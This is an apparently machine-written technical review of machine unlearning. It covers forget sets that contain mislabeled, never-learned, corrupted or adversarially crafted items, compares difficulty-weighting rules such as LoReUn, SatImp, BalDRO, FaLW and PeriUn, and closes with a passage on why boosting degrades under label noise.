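# Difficulty-weighted unlearning when the forget set contains mislabeled or poisoned examples

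## What a forget set is and how it can be wrong

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten". Hsu, Niroula and colleagues explain in *The Unseen Threat* (2026) that deleting someone's record from a database often does not satisfy this right, because a neural network can memorize its training data and outsiders can sometimes extract what it memorized. Developers may now also want to remove copyrighted books or hazardous biological knowledge from a language model, or undo the effect of training data that turned out to be mislabeled or tampered with by an attacker.

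### The retrained model as the standard

Whoever requests unlearning supplies a list of training examples to remove, called the forget set. The rest of the training data is the retain set. The surest way to honor the request is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the usual standard for judging methods that need less computation.

Write D for the training set, F for the forget set, R = D \ F for the retain set and A for the training procedure, so that the original model is A(D) and the retrained model is A(R). Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so A(R) is really a distribution over possible models. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, therefore define unlearning as a match between distributions. A method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of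 possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in B] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. At ε = δ = 0 the match is exact. For neural networks, the only known exact methods retrain all or part of the system. The others are approximate, and in general nobody knows their ε and δ. Researchers fall back on comparing the two models' accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and fresh test data, or on checking whether an attacker can tell forgotten examples from ones the model never saw.

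A model that has forgotten an example, in this sense, may still classify it correctly. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained. The retrained model classified 94.8% of the removed photographs correctly, about the same as its 94.3% on test photographs. It had trained on neither group, but most photographs in both resemble the ones it did train on. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) concludes that a method that drives accuracy on a random forget set far below test accuracy is moving the model away from the retrained one.

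Retraining a large language model is usually far too expensive. *Position* (2026) argues that retraining should still define the goal, and that researchers who cannot compare against a retrained model should justify a substitute or make a weaker claim, such as that the unlearned model no longer discloses the content.

The model and the forget set may also contain too little information to determine what retraining would produce. Suppose the model is just the average of the training numbers. The datasets {2, 4, 6} and {2, 6} both give 4. Removing the 6 and retraining gives 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so no rule that sees only the model (4) and the forget set (6) can be right both times. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a general impossibility result from cases like this. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reaches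 a related result for models trained in several stages, when the unlearning method uses only gradients from the forget set and does not know the training history.

### Three ways to make a model forget

Most methods start from the original model and fine-tune it on a sum of two terms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta; F) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; R),$$

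where θ stands for the model's parameters. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model forgets. The retain loss ℓ_r is typically the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, and the number γ ≥ 0 sets how much preserving the rest of the model counts. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and three choices of it come up again and again.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the probability π_θ(y|x) that the model gives to the right answer y for an input x. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set, by minimizing

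$$\ell_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The logarithm has no lower bound, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, use a linear classifier to show what goes wrong. If the classifier gives a forget example's label probability p, the gradient on that label's weights is (1 − p)x, where x is the example's input vector. Once the classifier has forgotten the example, p is close to 0, so the gradient stays near its maximum size. In their experiments on language models, general usefulness soon dropped to zero and the output turned to gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

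The factor (1 − p) also matters for faulty requests. Suppose the classifier has memorized one example, with p = 0.99, and never learned another, with p = 0.10. The factors are 0.01 and 0.90. If the inputs are of similar size, then even without a weighting rule, gradient ascent makes an initial update ninety times larger for the second example, which has nothing to remove.

Random relabeling avoids the bottomless loss. It gives each forget example a random wrong label y′ and trains the model on that label in the ordinary way. In the version that Fan and colleagues build on, the whole objective is

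$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F,\; y'\neq y}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta; x, y')\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[\ell_{\text{CE}}(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

with ℓ_CE the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and α in the role of γ. For language models the closest equivalent is to train on a substitute answer, such as "I don't know".

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' repair of gradient ascent. They took a method for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer, and kept only the half that deals with the rejected answer. The loss is

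$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],$$

where r is the example's current probability π_θ(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x), its probability under the original model, and β > 0 is a setting. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with a weight on each example:

$$W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\beta}}.$$

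Before the first step, the two models are the same and W = 1. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.18 when an example's probability is a tenth of its original value, so the updates from that example weaken as the model forgets it. As β approaches 0, this weakening disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

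NPO compares each example's current probability with its probability at the start of unlearning. An example the model never learned therefore starts at W = 1, just as a memorized one does, and the factor of ninety remains at the first step.

### Mislabeled data and mistaken requests

A photograph in a forget set has a class label, such as "cat", and its inclusion in the set marks it as an example to forget. Either the label or the inclusion can be wrong, and the two errors need opposite treatment.

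If the class label is wrong and the photograph was in the training data, the request to forget it may be perfectly right. Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, study this case. They train image classifiers on data with wrong labels, put the mislabeled images in the forget set and see how much accuracy comes back. On Food-101N, a collection of about 310,000 food photographs with an estimated 20% of labels wrong, the original classifier scored 71.3% on clean test images. Random relabeling brought it to 73.1% in 41 minutes, and retraining reached 74.2% in 422. (These are single runs.)

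Giving more weight to difficult examples could well be the right policy when the forget set is full of real labeling errors. Zhao and colleagues note that a model has to memorize a wrongly labeled example to reproduce its label, and they find that memorized examples are harder to unlearn. These errors are therefore difficult examples that the model should forget.

An example can also have a correct class label but be wrongly marked for forgetting. Automatic filters for label errors routinely make this mistake, flagging clean images along with mislabeled ones. Santana and Cordeiro tested what happens when the filter misses mislabeled images, but not what happens when it flags clean ones, which they list as a limitation. From here on, this report focuses mainly on such mistaken requests. A method's success at removing mislabeled data is little evidence of how well it handles them.

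An entry in a forget set is faulty if it does not belong there given the set's purpose, whatever effect removing it has on accuracy. In another of Santana and Cordeiro's experiments, pictures from outside the ten classes, each with an arbitrary label, replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These pictures did not belong in the training data, yet retraining without them lowered test accuracy from 95.1% to 91.0%, apparently because the network had learned something about images even from badly labeled photographs. Valid privacy requests can also lower accuracy.

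### Four kinds of faulty item

Faulty items reach a forget set by different routes:

- *Wrongly included:* a filter for label errors flags a correctly labeled photograph of a cat.
- *Never learned:* someone asks a chatbot's maker to erase their home address, which the model never picked up.
- *Corrupted:* the passage to forget arrives with a third of its words blanked out, or with the wrong label attached.
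- *Crafted:* an attacker submits a photograph with pixels altered so that unlearning it wrecks the classifier.

The share of the forget set that such items make up is its contamination rate.

The retrained model is a poor reference for judging some of these errors. If a cat photograph is wrongly included in the forget set, the retrained model is trained without it, so a method that matches that model perfectly reproduces the mistake. A fairer comparison is a model retrained on everything except the valid forget entries. The photograph also loses the protection of the retain loss, which doesn't count examples in the forget set. Unlearning it may also harm performance on similar retained examples. Zhao and colleagues found that relabeling methods do very badly when the model represents forget and retain examples similarly, and they suspect that forcing a wrong class on one example makes the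 model misclassify similar retained examples too. A clean photograph flagged by accident probably has many similar examples in the retain set.

Unlearning should do nothing for a never-learned item. The item was not in D, so the retrained model is the same whether or not the item is on the list. Ordinary users can hardly avoid requesting the removal of such items. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who discovers that a chatbot can reveal some of their details. The person can list the details they want removed but cannot see which ones the model memorized.

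Kim and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors. They ran 60 steps of gradient ascent on pairs the model had learned, with no faulty items in the forget set. The model's average probability for the right answers about other authors still fell from 0.995 to 0.66. When they added an equal number of faulty items, pairs the model had never seen, that probability fell to 0.41 instead, and the model forgot the learned pairs about as much as before.

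Corrupted items are harder to judge. A passage with missing words was not literally in the training data, so under a strict reading the method should ignore it, but the requester obviously meant the original. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the damaged passage as a request to forget the original. They study masked, paraphrased and watermarked text (watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written), and measure whether unlearning the damaged copy also removes knowledge of the original. Their concern is that corruption could keep the model from forgetting the original, whereas unlearning an item the model never learned mainly risks harming what it should keep.

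Most unlearning methods assume that F is part of D without checking, and an attacker can exploit this with crafted items. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, start from real training images and adjust the pixels to make the retain loss after unlearning as large as possible. Test accuracy fell as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Strictly, a crafted image is also one the model never learned, but the attacker has searched for the version that does the most damage, so results on accidental errors give no upper limit on what an attacker can do.

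The opposite error is to omit examples that belong in the forget set. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set and assumed that the developer finds only some of the manipulated examples. Even when 80% were identified, retraining without them did not remove the harm, because the new model learned the same harmful behavior from the 20% still in the retain set. Omission is a serious problem in practice, but reweighting the forget set cannot fix it directly, since an omitted example has no weight to adjust.

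Many recent methods give more weight to the examples in the forget set that seem hardest to forget, much as boosting gives more weight to the examples a classifier gets wrong. Suppose 5% of a forget set is faulty. With equal weights, the faulty items hold 5% of the total weight, but if each gets ten times the weight of a valid item, they hold about a third. Whether faulty items get extra weight depends on how the method measures difficulty. For example, a model already assigns a low probability to an address it never learned. A rule that favors high remaining probability would give that address little weight, while a rule that favors low probability would give it a lot. If a method rates faulty items as hardest to forget, they could dominate the update.

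## How unlearning methods weight hard-to-forget examples

Gradient ascent on a forget set removes some examples from the model within a few steps and takes longer to remove others. If the developer continues until the slower ones are gone, the model does worse on the ones it forgot quickly than a retrained model would. Difficulty weighting gives the harder examples a larger share of each update to even out the pace. Researchers define "hard to forget" differently, and some of their definitions contradict each other.

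### What counts as hard to forget

The simplest measure of how hard an example is to forget is the model's loss on it, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the example's label. In *LoReUn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) unlearned CIFAR-10 photographs and found that the ones the model still got right had, on average, a lower loss before unlearning than the ones it now got wrong. They concluded that low-loss examples are hard to forget because the model has learned them well.

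The comparison's own retrained model classified 94.5% of the removed photographs correctly, so most of the photographs that the unlearned model still classifies correctly are not failures to forget. The comparison nevertheless counts all of them as failures.

Zhao and colleagues start from what retraining would change. Their measure is the memorization score, which compares models trained with example i and models trained without it:

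$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

A score near 0 means that training on the example makes no difference to whether models get it right, and a score near 1 means that models get it right only if they trained on it.

Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, middling and high scores. They graded each unlearning method by a "tug-of-war" score,

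$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_F)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

where each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. A perfect match scores 1. Most methods scored lower as memorization rose. On the least memorized images, the original model scored well with no unlearning at all.

Random relabeling showed the reverse trend, doing better on highly memorized images. It sharply lowers accuracy on the forget set, which matches retraining only on examples the retrained model would also get wrong. How hard an example is to unlearn therefore depends partly on the method.

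Difficulty can also come from the retain set. Zhao and colleagues measure how entangled the two sets are inside the network:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\|\phi_i-\mu_R\|^2 + \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\|\phi_j-\mu_F\|^2}{\frac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}.$$

Here φ is the network's internal representation of an image just before the final classification step, and μ_R, μ_F and μ are its averages over the retain set, the forget set and all the training data. The score is high when both sets spread widely around nearly the same center. Every method they tried did worse at high entanglement. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) also measure hardness by the similarity between forget and retain data. They use it to warn the developer when further forgetting must reduce performance on the retain set and stopping is worth considering. That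 warning could be useful when a filter has flagged clean photographs by mistake. The entanglement score, however, describes a whole forget set and does not weight individual examples.

For language models, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, borrow an idea from neuroscience: long-term memories tend to survive minor brain injuries. They add small random noise δ to the model's parameters θ and record how much the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) moves, relative to its starting value:

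$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_t \frac{\log p_t(\theta)-\log p_t(\theta+\delta)}{\log p_t(\theta)}\right|.$$

Feng and colleagues call this Memory Removal Difficulty, although a smaller value means that the text resists change and is harder to forget. On ten samples from each of two benchmarks, the samples with smaller values did need more unlearning steps. Text that occurred often, or to which the model already assigned high probability, was rated hard to forget, while text with rare words or complex sentences was rated easy. The formula does not guarantee this pattern, because the denominator is close to zero for a confident token, which pushes the value up. The evidence for the pattern is therefore their measurements, which cover only forty samples.

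These measures can rank the same two examples in opposite orders. Suppose the training data contains an ordinary photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog mislabeled "cat", and the trained model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for the first and 0.80 for the second. The losses are 0.01 and 0.22, so by loss the ordinary cat is harder to forget. A model retrained without both photographs still recognizes the cat, so the cat photograph's memorization score is close to 0. The retrained model classifies the dog as a dog, so the mislabeled photograph scores close to 1 and is much harder to forget by this measure.

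The conflict also appears in real data. Memorization scores take a lot of computation, and Zhao and colleagues found that a measure of the model's confidence, which takes much less, could replace them. The two were negatively correlated, with the model less confident on more memorized images. Memory Removal Difficulty mostly agrees with loss, since it also rates common, probable text as hard to forget.

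Loss measures roughly how much work it takes to make the model fail on an example, while memorization measures how far retraining would move the model's answer. Memorization is the better guide for matching the retrained model, but most weighting rules use something close to loss, which takes almost no compute.

### The weighting rules

Li and colleagues' method, LoReUn, multiplies each example's forget loss by

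$$w = \exp(-\ell/\tau),$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on the example's own label and τ is a temperature. A low temperature makes the weights very unequal and a high one makes them nearly equal. The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1 within each batch, the small group of examples that the model processes at one step. LoReUn-s takes ℓ from the original model and keeps it fixed. LoReUn-d recomputes it as unlearning proceeds, so an example loses weight as the model forgets it.

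A weight that falls in this way is a saturation weight, a term from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*. They contrast it with an importance weight, which favors the tokens that matter most to an answer's meaning. To find those tokens, Yang and colleagues labeled the TOFU answers by hand, with four people checking each one. The important tokens tended to be the ones to which the model gave low probability. That let them replace the labels with a formula, and their method, SatImp, multiplies the two kinds of weight for each token:

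$$w = p^{a}(1-p)^{b}.$$

The factor p^a is the saturation part of the weight, and (1 − p)^b is the importance part. The weight peaks at p = a/(a + b). Yang and colleagues used a = 5 and b = 1 on TOFU, which puts the peak at 0.83, so the rule as they ran it is mostly a saturation rule. They also found that NPO's built-in weight mainly tracks saturation, whereas earlier work had taken it to pick out key tokens.

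Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, derive their weights from distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. DRO minimizes the average under the worst reweighting of the data that stays within a set distance of equal weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\text{KL}(Q\|F)\le\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell_f(z;\theta)\big].$$

Q is a set of weights on the forget examples, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far Q is from equal weights, and η is the limit. If a penalty of T times the divergence replaces the hard limit, the worst weights have a simple form:

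$$Q(z)\propto\exp\big(\ell_f(z;\theta)/T\big).$$

Substituting these weights back into the problem gives a smooth loss, T·log of the average of exp(ℓ_f/T), which Shao and colleagues call BalDRO-DV. The weights approach equality as T grows, and all the weight shifts to the example with the highest forget loss as T approaches zero. A cruder version, BalDRO-G, keeps only the half of each batch with the highest forget loss.

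Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is known to be sensitive to outliers because it emphasizes high-loss examples, which in ordinary training are often mislabeled. Here the loss is the *forget* loss, which is high when the model still remembers an example well. The worst case is therefore the example the model remembers best, which need not be an outlier.

FaLW, by Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FaLW*, is the only one of these rules to estimate where forgetting should stop. It compares p with the probabilities that the current model gives to held-out images of the same class:

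$$w = 1+\text{sign}(z)\,\tanh(|z|)^{1/B},\qquad z=\frac{p-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for the held-out images. The weight lies between 0 and 2. The factor B is larger for classes with few images in the forget set and makes their weights react more sharply.

Suppose μ_c = 0.80, σ_c = 0.15 and B = 1. FaLW then gives an image at p = 0.99 a weight of 1.85 and an image at p = 0.10 a weight close to zero, so it discounts items that the model never learned. A retrained model might also give the ordinary cat photograph 0.99, but FaLW nearly doubles the photograph's weight because it compares p with the class average. An image exactly at the class average, which is the target, still gets a weight of 1.

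### A power of the remaining probability

LoReUn-d, the saturation part of SatImp and BalDRO-DV come from different arguments, yet they coincide when the forget loss is that of gradient ascent, ℓ_f = log p:

- BalDRO-DV: exp(log p / T) = p^(1/T)
- LoReUn-d: exp(−(−log p) / τ) = p^(1/τ)
- SatImp with b = 0: p^a

All three weight an example by a power of the probability the model still assigns to it. NPO does something similar once an example is mostly forgotten. When the example's current probability p is much smaller than its original probability p₀, NPO's weight is close to 2(p/p₀)^β, which is proportional to a power of the fraction of the original probability that remains.

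This helps with one kind of faulty item, those the model never learned. The table shows the rules applied to the two earlier examples, one memorized (p = 0.99) and one never learned (p = 0.10).

| Weight | At p = 0.99 | At p = 0.10 | Update, never-learned : memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 90 : 1 |
| p^0.1 (LoReUn-d, τ = 10) | 0.999 | 0.794 | 72 : 1 |
| p^0.5 (BalDRO-DV, T = 2) | 0.995 | 0.316 | 29 : 1 |
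| p (either rule at temperature 1) | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9 : 1 |
| p⁵(1 − p) (SatImp) | 0.0095 | 0.000009 | 1 : 12 |
| 1 − p (importance only) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 8,100 : 1 |

Saturation weights shrink the never-learned item's lead, but at mild settings most of it remains. SatImp's steep exponent reverses the lead. An importance weight with no saturation part greatly widens it, because it adds weight at low probability, where the gradient is already larger.

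Importance weights, like those of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, favor examples with low probability, whereas saturation weights favor examples that the model still gets right. Of the faulty items, saturation weights favor only those wrongly included in the forget set. A clean, typical photograph starts with p near 1 and gets nearly full weight. Similar photographs in the retain set may also keep its probability high while those of other forget examples fall, which would increase its share of the batch.

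The match between the rules has limits. SatImp works on single tokens, while BalDRO-DV works on whole answers, whose probability is the product over all their tokens. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a fifty-token answer 0.005. At T = 1 the short answer would get 68 times the weight of the long one, though the model knows both equally well token by token. (Averaging the loss over tokens would remove this effect.)

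BalDRO-DV and LoReUn also make the weights in each batch add up to 1, so the push to forget does not weaken even when the model has forgotten every example in the batch. Under SatImp and NPO, the weights instead fall towards zero.

A different forget loss changes BalDRO-DV's weights too. With NPO's loss they become

$$\exp(\ell_{\text{NPO}}/T) = (1+r^{\beta})^{2/(\beta T)},$$

where r is again the ratio of current to original probability. Every example starts at r = 1, so the weights are equal at first, even for never-learned items. The most that a fully remembered example can outweigh a fully forgotten one is 2^(2/(βT)). At T = 2 that is 2 to 1 when β = 1, but 1,024 to 1 when β = 0.1.

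With random relabeling, the forget loss is high when the model gives the *new* label a low probability. Suppose a forget set contains a dog photograph wrongly labeled "cat", the model never learned that wrong label, and the new random label is "truck". The model gives "truck" almost no probability, just as it does for a memorized photograph of a cat, so BalDRO-DV would weight both heavily. LoReUn would not weight both heavily, because it bases its weights on the original label, regardless of the forget loss.

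### How much weighting helps on clean forget sets

The published tests of these rules use forget sets with no deliberately added errors. Shao and colleagues report some of the largest gains, for unlearning 1% of the TOFU data from LLaMA-2-7B. Their main measure, forget quality, comes from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's answers with the retrained model's. The best possible score is 1.

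| Method | Forget quality | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.001 | 0.628 |
| NPO | 0.766 | 0.578 |
| NPO + BalDRO-G | 0.919 | 0.613 |
| NPO + BalDRO-DV | 0.990 | 0.582 |

The differences in forget quality on the 1% TOFU set are less impressive than they look, because the set has only forty questions and the score can take only certain values. Five consecutive possible scores are 0.405, 0.579, 0.766, 0.919 and 0.990, so the improvement from 0.766 to 0.990 is two steps. BalDRO-DV's improvement from 0.628 to 0.965 on the 5% set is firmer evidence of a real gain, because that set has five times as many questions.

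The gain also depends on the temperature. With the retain loss at equal weight (γ = 1), Shao and colleagues found:

| T | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.405 | 0.990 | 0.766 | 0.579 |

Only T = 2 beat plain NPO, which scored 0.766. At T = 1 the weighted method did clearly worse, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the model focusing too much on the most difficult examples. The result at T = 10 is harder to explain, because the weights there should be closer to equal and the result closer to plain NPO, yet the score was one step lower. Some of the variation in the table is probably unrelated to weighting.

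The weighting may also overshoot. Shao and colleagues ran attacks that use the model's loss to try to tell forget examples from examples the model never saw. A score of 0.5 means that the attacker is guessing, and the retrained model scored 0.498. NPO scored 0.468, and NPO with BalDRO-DV scored 0.348. Shao and colleagues interpret the drop as stronger suppression of the traces of training. But a score well below 0.5 also helps an attacker, who can reverse the guesses because forgotten examples now tend to have higher loss than unseen ones. Adding BalDRO-DV to SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model, lowered the score from 0.493 to 0.177.

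Yang and colleagues regard forget quality, which compares a model's answers with those of a retrained model, as a poor measure for language models, because a method can suppress the unwanted text well and still differ from retraining. On the same model and the same 1% of TOFU, SatImp cut the model's ability to reproduce the forget answers word for word to 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.106 for NPO, and it preserved more of the other answers (0.803 against 0.669). When they removed 10% of TOFU, though, SatImp's forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁸, meaning that its answers clearly differed from the retrained model's. SatImp's results are therefore weaker evidence of success if the goal is to match the retrained model.

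SatImp lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. But it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 58.5% to 32.0%.

Yang and colleagues also varied the exponents. Steeper weights protected the rest of the model better, but the model forgot less. Weighting tokens generally worked better than weighting whole answers, and smooth weights worked better than rules that keep some tokens and drop the others.

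For image classifiers, the gains are mostly small. Li and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 and averaged each method's distance from the retrained model over four measures (the three accuracies and a privacy attack). LoReUn-d reduced that distance from 1.29 to 1.05 percentage points for gradient ascent with a retain loss, and from 1.39 to 1.27 for random relabeling. Nearly all of the gain for gradient ascent came from the privacy measure. The tug-of-war score barely changed for gradient ascent and fell slightly for relabeling.

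For gradient ascent with a retain loss, the tug-of-war score was best at a temperature of 10. At that temperature, an example with p = 0.5 gets 93% of the weight of one with p = 1, so the best version of LoReUn in that test was close to unweighted. With random relabeling, low temperatures sharply reduced accuracy on the retain and test sets. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs careful tuning.

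FaLW helped more, in a setting where weighting all examples equally works badly. Yu and colleagues studied forget sets dominated by a few classes, as might happen when a shop deletes one customer's history. They removed 30% of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and compared FaLW with SalUn, which is random relabeling restricted to the most relevant parameters. On the most imbalanced forget set, FaLW reduced the average gap to the retrained model from 2.29 to 1.30 points. Accuracy on the rarest classes in that forget set was still 13 points below the retrained model's.

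### The case for leaving confident examples alone

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with the easy examples. They use Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) to set how often each example is sampled during unlearning. With NPO on TOFU, this raised their average forgetting score from 0.936 to 0.946 and their average usefulness score from 0.773 to 0.801. But their printed sampling formula favors hard examples, because it makes an example's chance of selection proportional to 1/MRD, and a small MRD means a hard example. Unless their code differs from the formula, the gains are evidence for favoring hard examples.

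*PeriUn* (Yoo, Han and colleagues, 2026) challenges saturation weighting more clearly. It compared original and retrained image classifiers on each image in the same forget set. The retrained model was usually confident on the images where the original model was most confident. The predictions that changed from right to wrong were mainly on images where the original model already had low confidence. *PeriUn* therefore ranks the forget set by the model's highest class probability and unlearns only the least confident fraction α.

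With random relabeling on CIFAR-100, this raised the tug-of-war score (here out of 100) from 59.3 to 95.7. With SalUn on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, the score rose from 74.0 to 96.1 for one network. With gradient ascent, it barely changed. This pattern makes sense because relabeling forces a wrong answer on every image it touches, including those a retrained model would still get right, and skipping those images prevents the damage. Zhao and colleagues had a similar result on CIFAR-10. They split a forget set by memorization score, left the least memorized third alone, and used gentler and then harsher methods on the other two. This achieved a tug-of-war score of 0.965, compared with 0.731 for SalUn applied to the whole set at once.

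Li and colleagues give confident images more weight and Yoo and colleagues give them none, yet both report improvements on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Their different baselines partly explain how both could improve. Plain random relabeling scored 96.9 in Li and colleagues' experiments but 84.8 in Yoo and colleagues', which used a smaller forget set and different settings. Yoo and colleagues' method, PeriUn, scored 97.8, which is 13 points above their own baseline but only about one point above Li and colleagues'. Even so, when the aim is to match retraining and the method is relabeling, the evidence favors giving confident images no weight.

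The best fraction to select varies by dataset. Setting α = 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 84.1, while SalUn without any selection scored 94.6. Selection can also weaken privacy, because an image that the method skips can keep traces of training even if its predicted class would not change. A person who asks for deletion may care whether anyone can tell that their photograph was in the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, a privacy attack classified about 51% of the forget set as unseen after PeriUn, compared with 63% after retraining.

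PeriUn also changes which faulty items do harm. It would usually skip a clean, typical photograph that a filter flagged by mistake, the kind of item that saturation weights emphasize, but it can overrepresent unusual items. Suppose a forget set of 1,000 images contains 50 that the model never learned and classifies with low confidence. If these are among the least confident and α = 0.1, they make up half of the 100 images that PeriUn unlearns, although they are only 5% of the forget set.

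## Why boosting fails on mislabeled examples

Boosting combines many crude classifiers into an accurate one, training each new classifier mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Researchers noticed in the 1990s that boosting works badly when some training labels are wrong. They have since measured the effect and proved that it also occurs in much gentler versions of boosting, but they still disagree about the cause.

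### How AdaBoost shifts weight

Freund and Schapire (1997) introduced AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. AdaBoost needs a weak learner, which is any procedure that produces classifiers somewhat better than guessing. A rule that tests a single feature is often enough.

Suppose there are m training examples, each with an input x_i and a label y_i of +1 or −1. Every example starts with weight D₁(i) = 1/m. Each round t then has four steps:

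1. The weak learner trains on the weighted examples and returns a classifier h_t.
2. AdaBoost computes the weighted error ε_t, the total weight of the examples that h_t gets wrong.
3. It gives h_t a vote coefficient α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε_t)/ε_t). A classifier no better than guessing (ε_t = 0.5) gets no vote, and a more accurate one gets a larger vote.
4. It updates the weights:

$$D_{t+1}(i)=\frac{D_t(i)\,\exp(-\alpha_t\,y_i\,h_t(x_i))}{Z_t},$$

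where Z_t rescales the weights to add up to 1. The exponent is positive if h_t got the example wrong and negative if it got it right. The final classifier takes the weighted vote of all the h_t.

At a weighted error of 0.3, the vote coefficient is 0.42. Before rescaling, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by 1.53 and the weight of each correctly classified one by 0.65, so the ratio between the two weights grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the error stays at 0.3 for ten rounds, an example misclassified in every round ends up with about 4,800 times the weight of one always classified correctly.

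The update always leaves the examples that h_t just missed with exactly half of the total weight. In this case their share rises from 30% to 50%. If the weak learner returned the same classifier again, its weighted error would now be 0.5, so it has to find a different one. This is how boosting makes progress. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, give a bound on the final classifier's error on the training set:

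$$\text{training error}\;\le\;\prod_t 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}.$$

With ε_t = 0.3 in every round, the bound after 100 rounds is 0.00016. On 5,000 training examples, that means no errors at all.

The bound counts errors against the training labels, whether or not they are correct. If 500 of the 5,000 labels are wrong and the weak learner still has an error of 0.3 in every round, the final classifier reproduces all 500 wrong labels.

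### Experiments with wrong labels

In *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm* (1996), Freund and Schapire boosted a simple classifier on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service and looked at the images with the largest weights. Some were "very atypical or wrongly labeled". Others, which became more common in later rounds, were pairs of similar images with different labels, such as a 4 and a 9 that looked alike. Three years later, they wrote that large weights help to identify outliers but become harmful when there are very many of them.

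In that first paper, boosting did very well on 27 standard data sets with no added errors. The paper compared it with bagging, which trains each classifier on a random resample of the data and gives every classifier an equal vote. With single-feature rules as the weak learner, boosting cut the error rate by 55% on average and bagging by 11%. With C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, the reductions were 25% and 20%.

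Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared boosting, bagging and randomization, all using C4.5, with and without added label errors. Randomization picks each branching rule at random from the 20 best candidates. On 33 data sets without added label errors, boosting was significantly better than bagging on eight and worse on one.

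He then took nine of these data sets and changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels to a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives boosting's wins, losses and ties.

| Labels changed | Boosting against bagging | Boosting against a single tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–0–4 | 6–0–3 |
| 5% | 1–5–3 | 3–3–3 |
| 10% | 1–6–2 | 2–3–4 |
| 20% | 0–6–3 | 3–6–0 |

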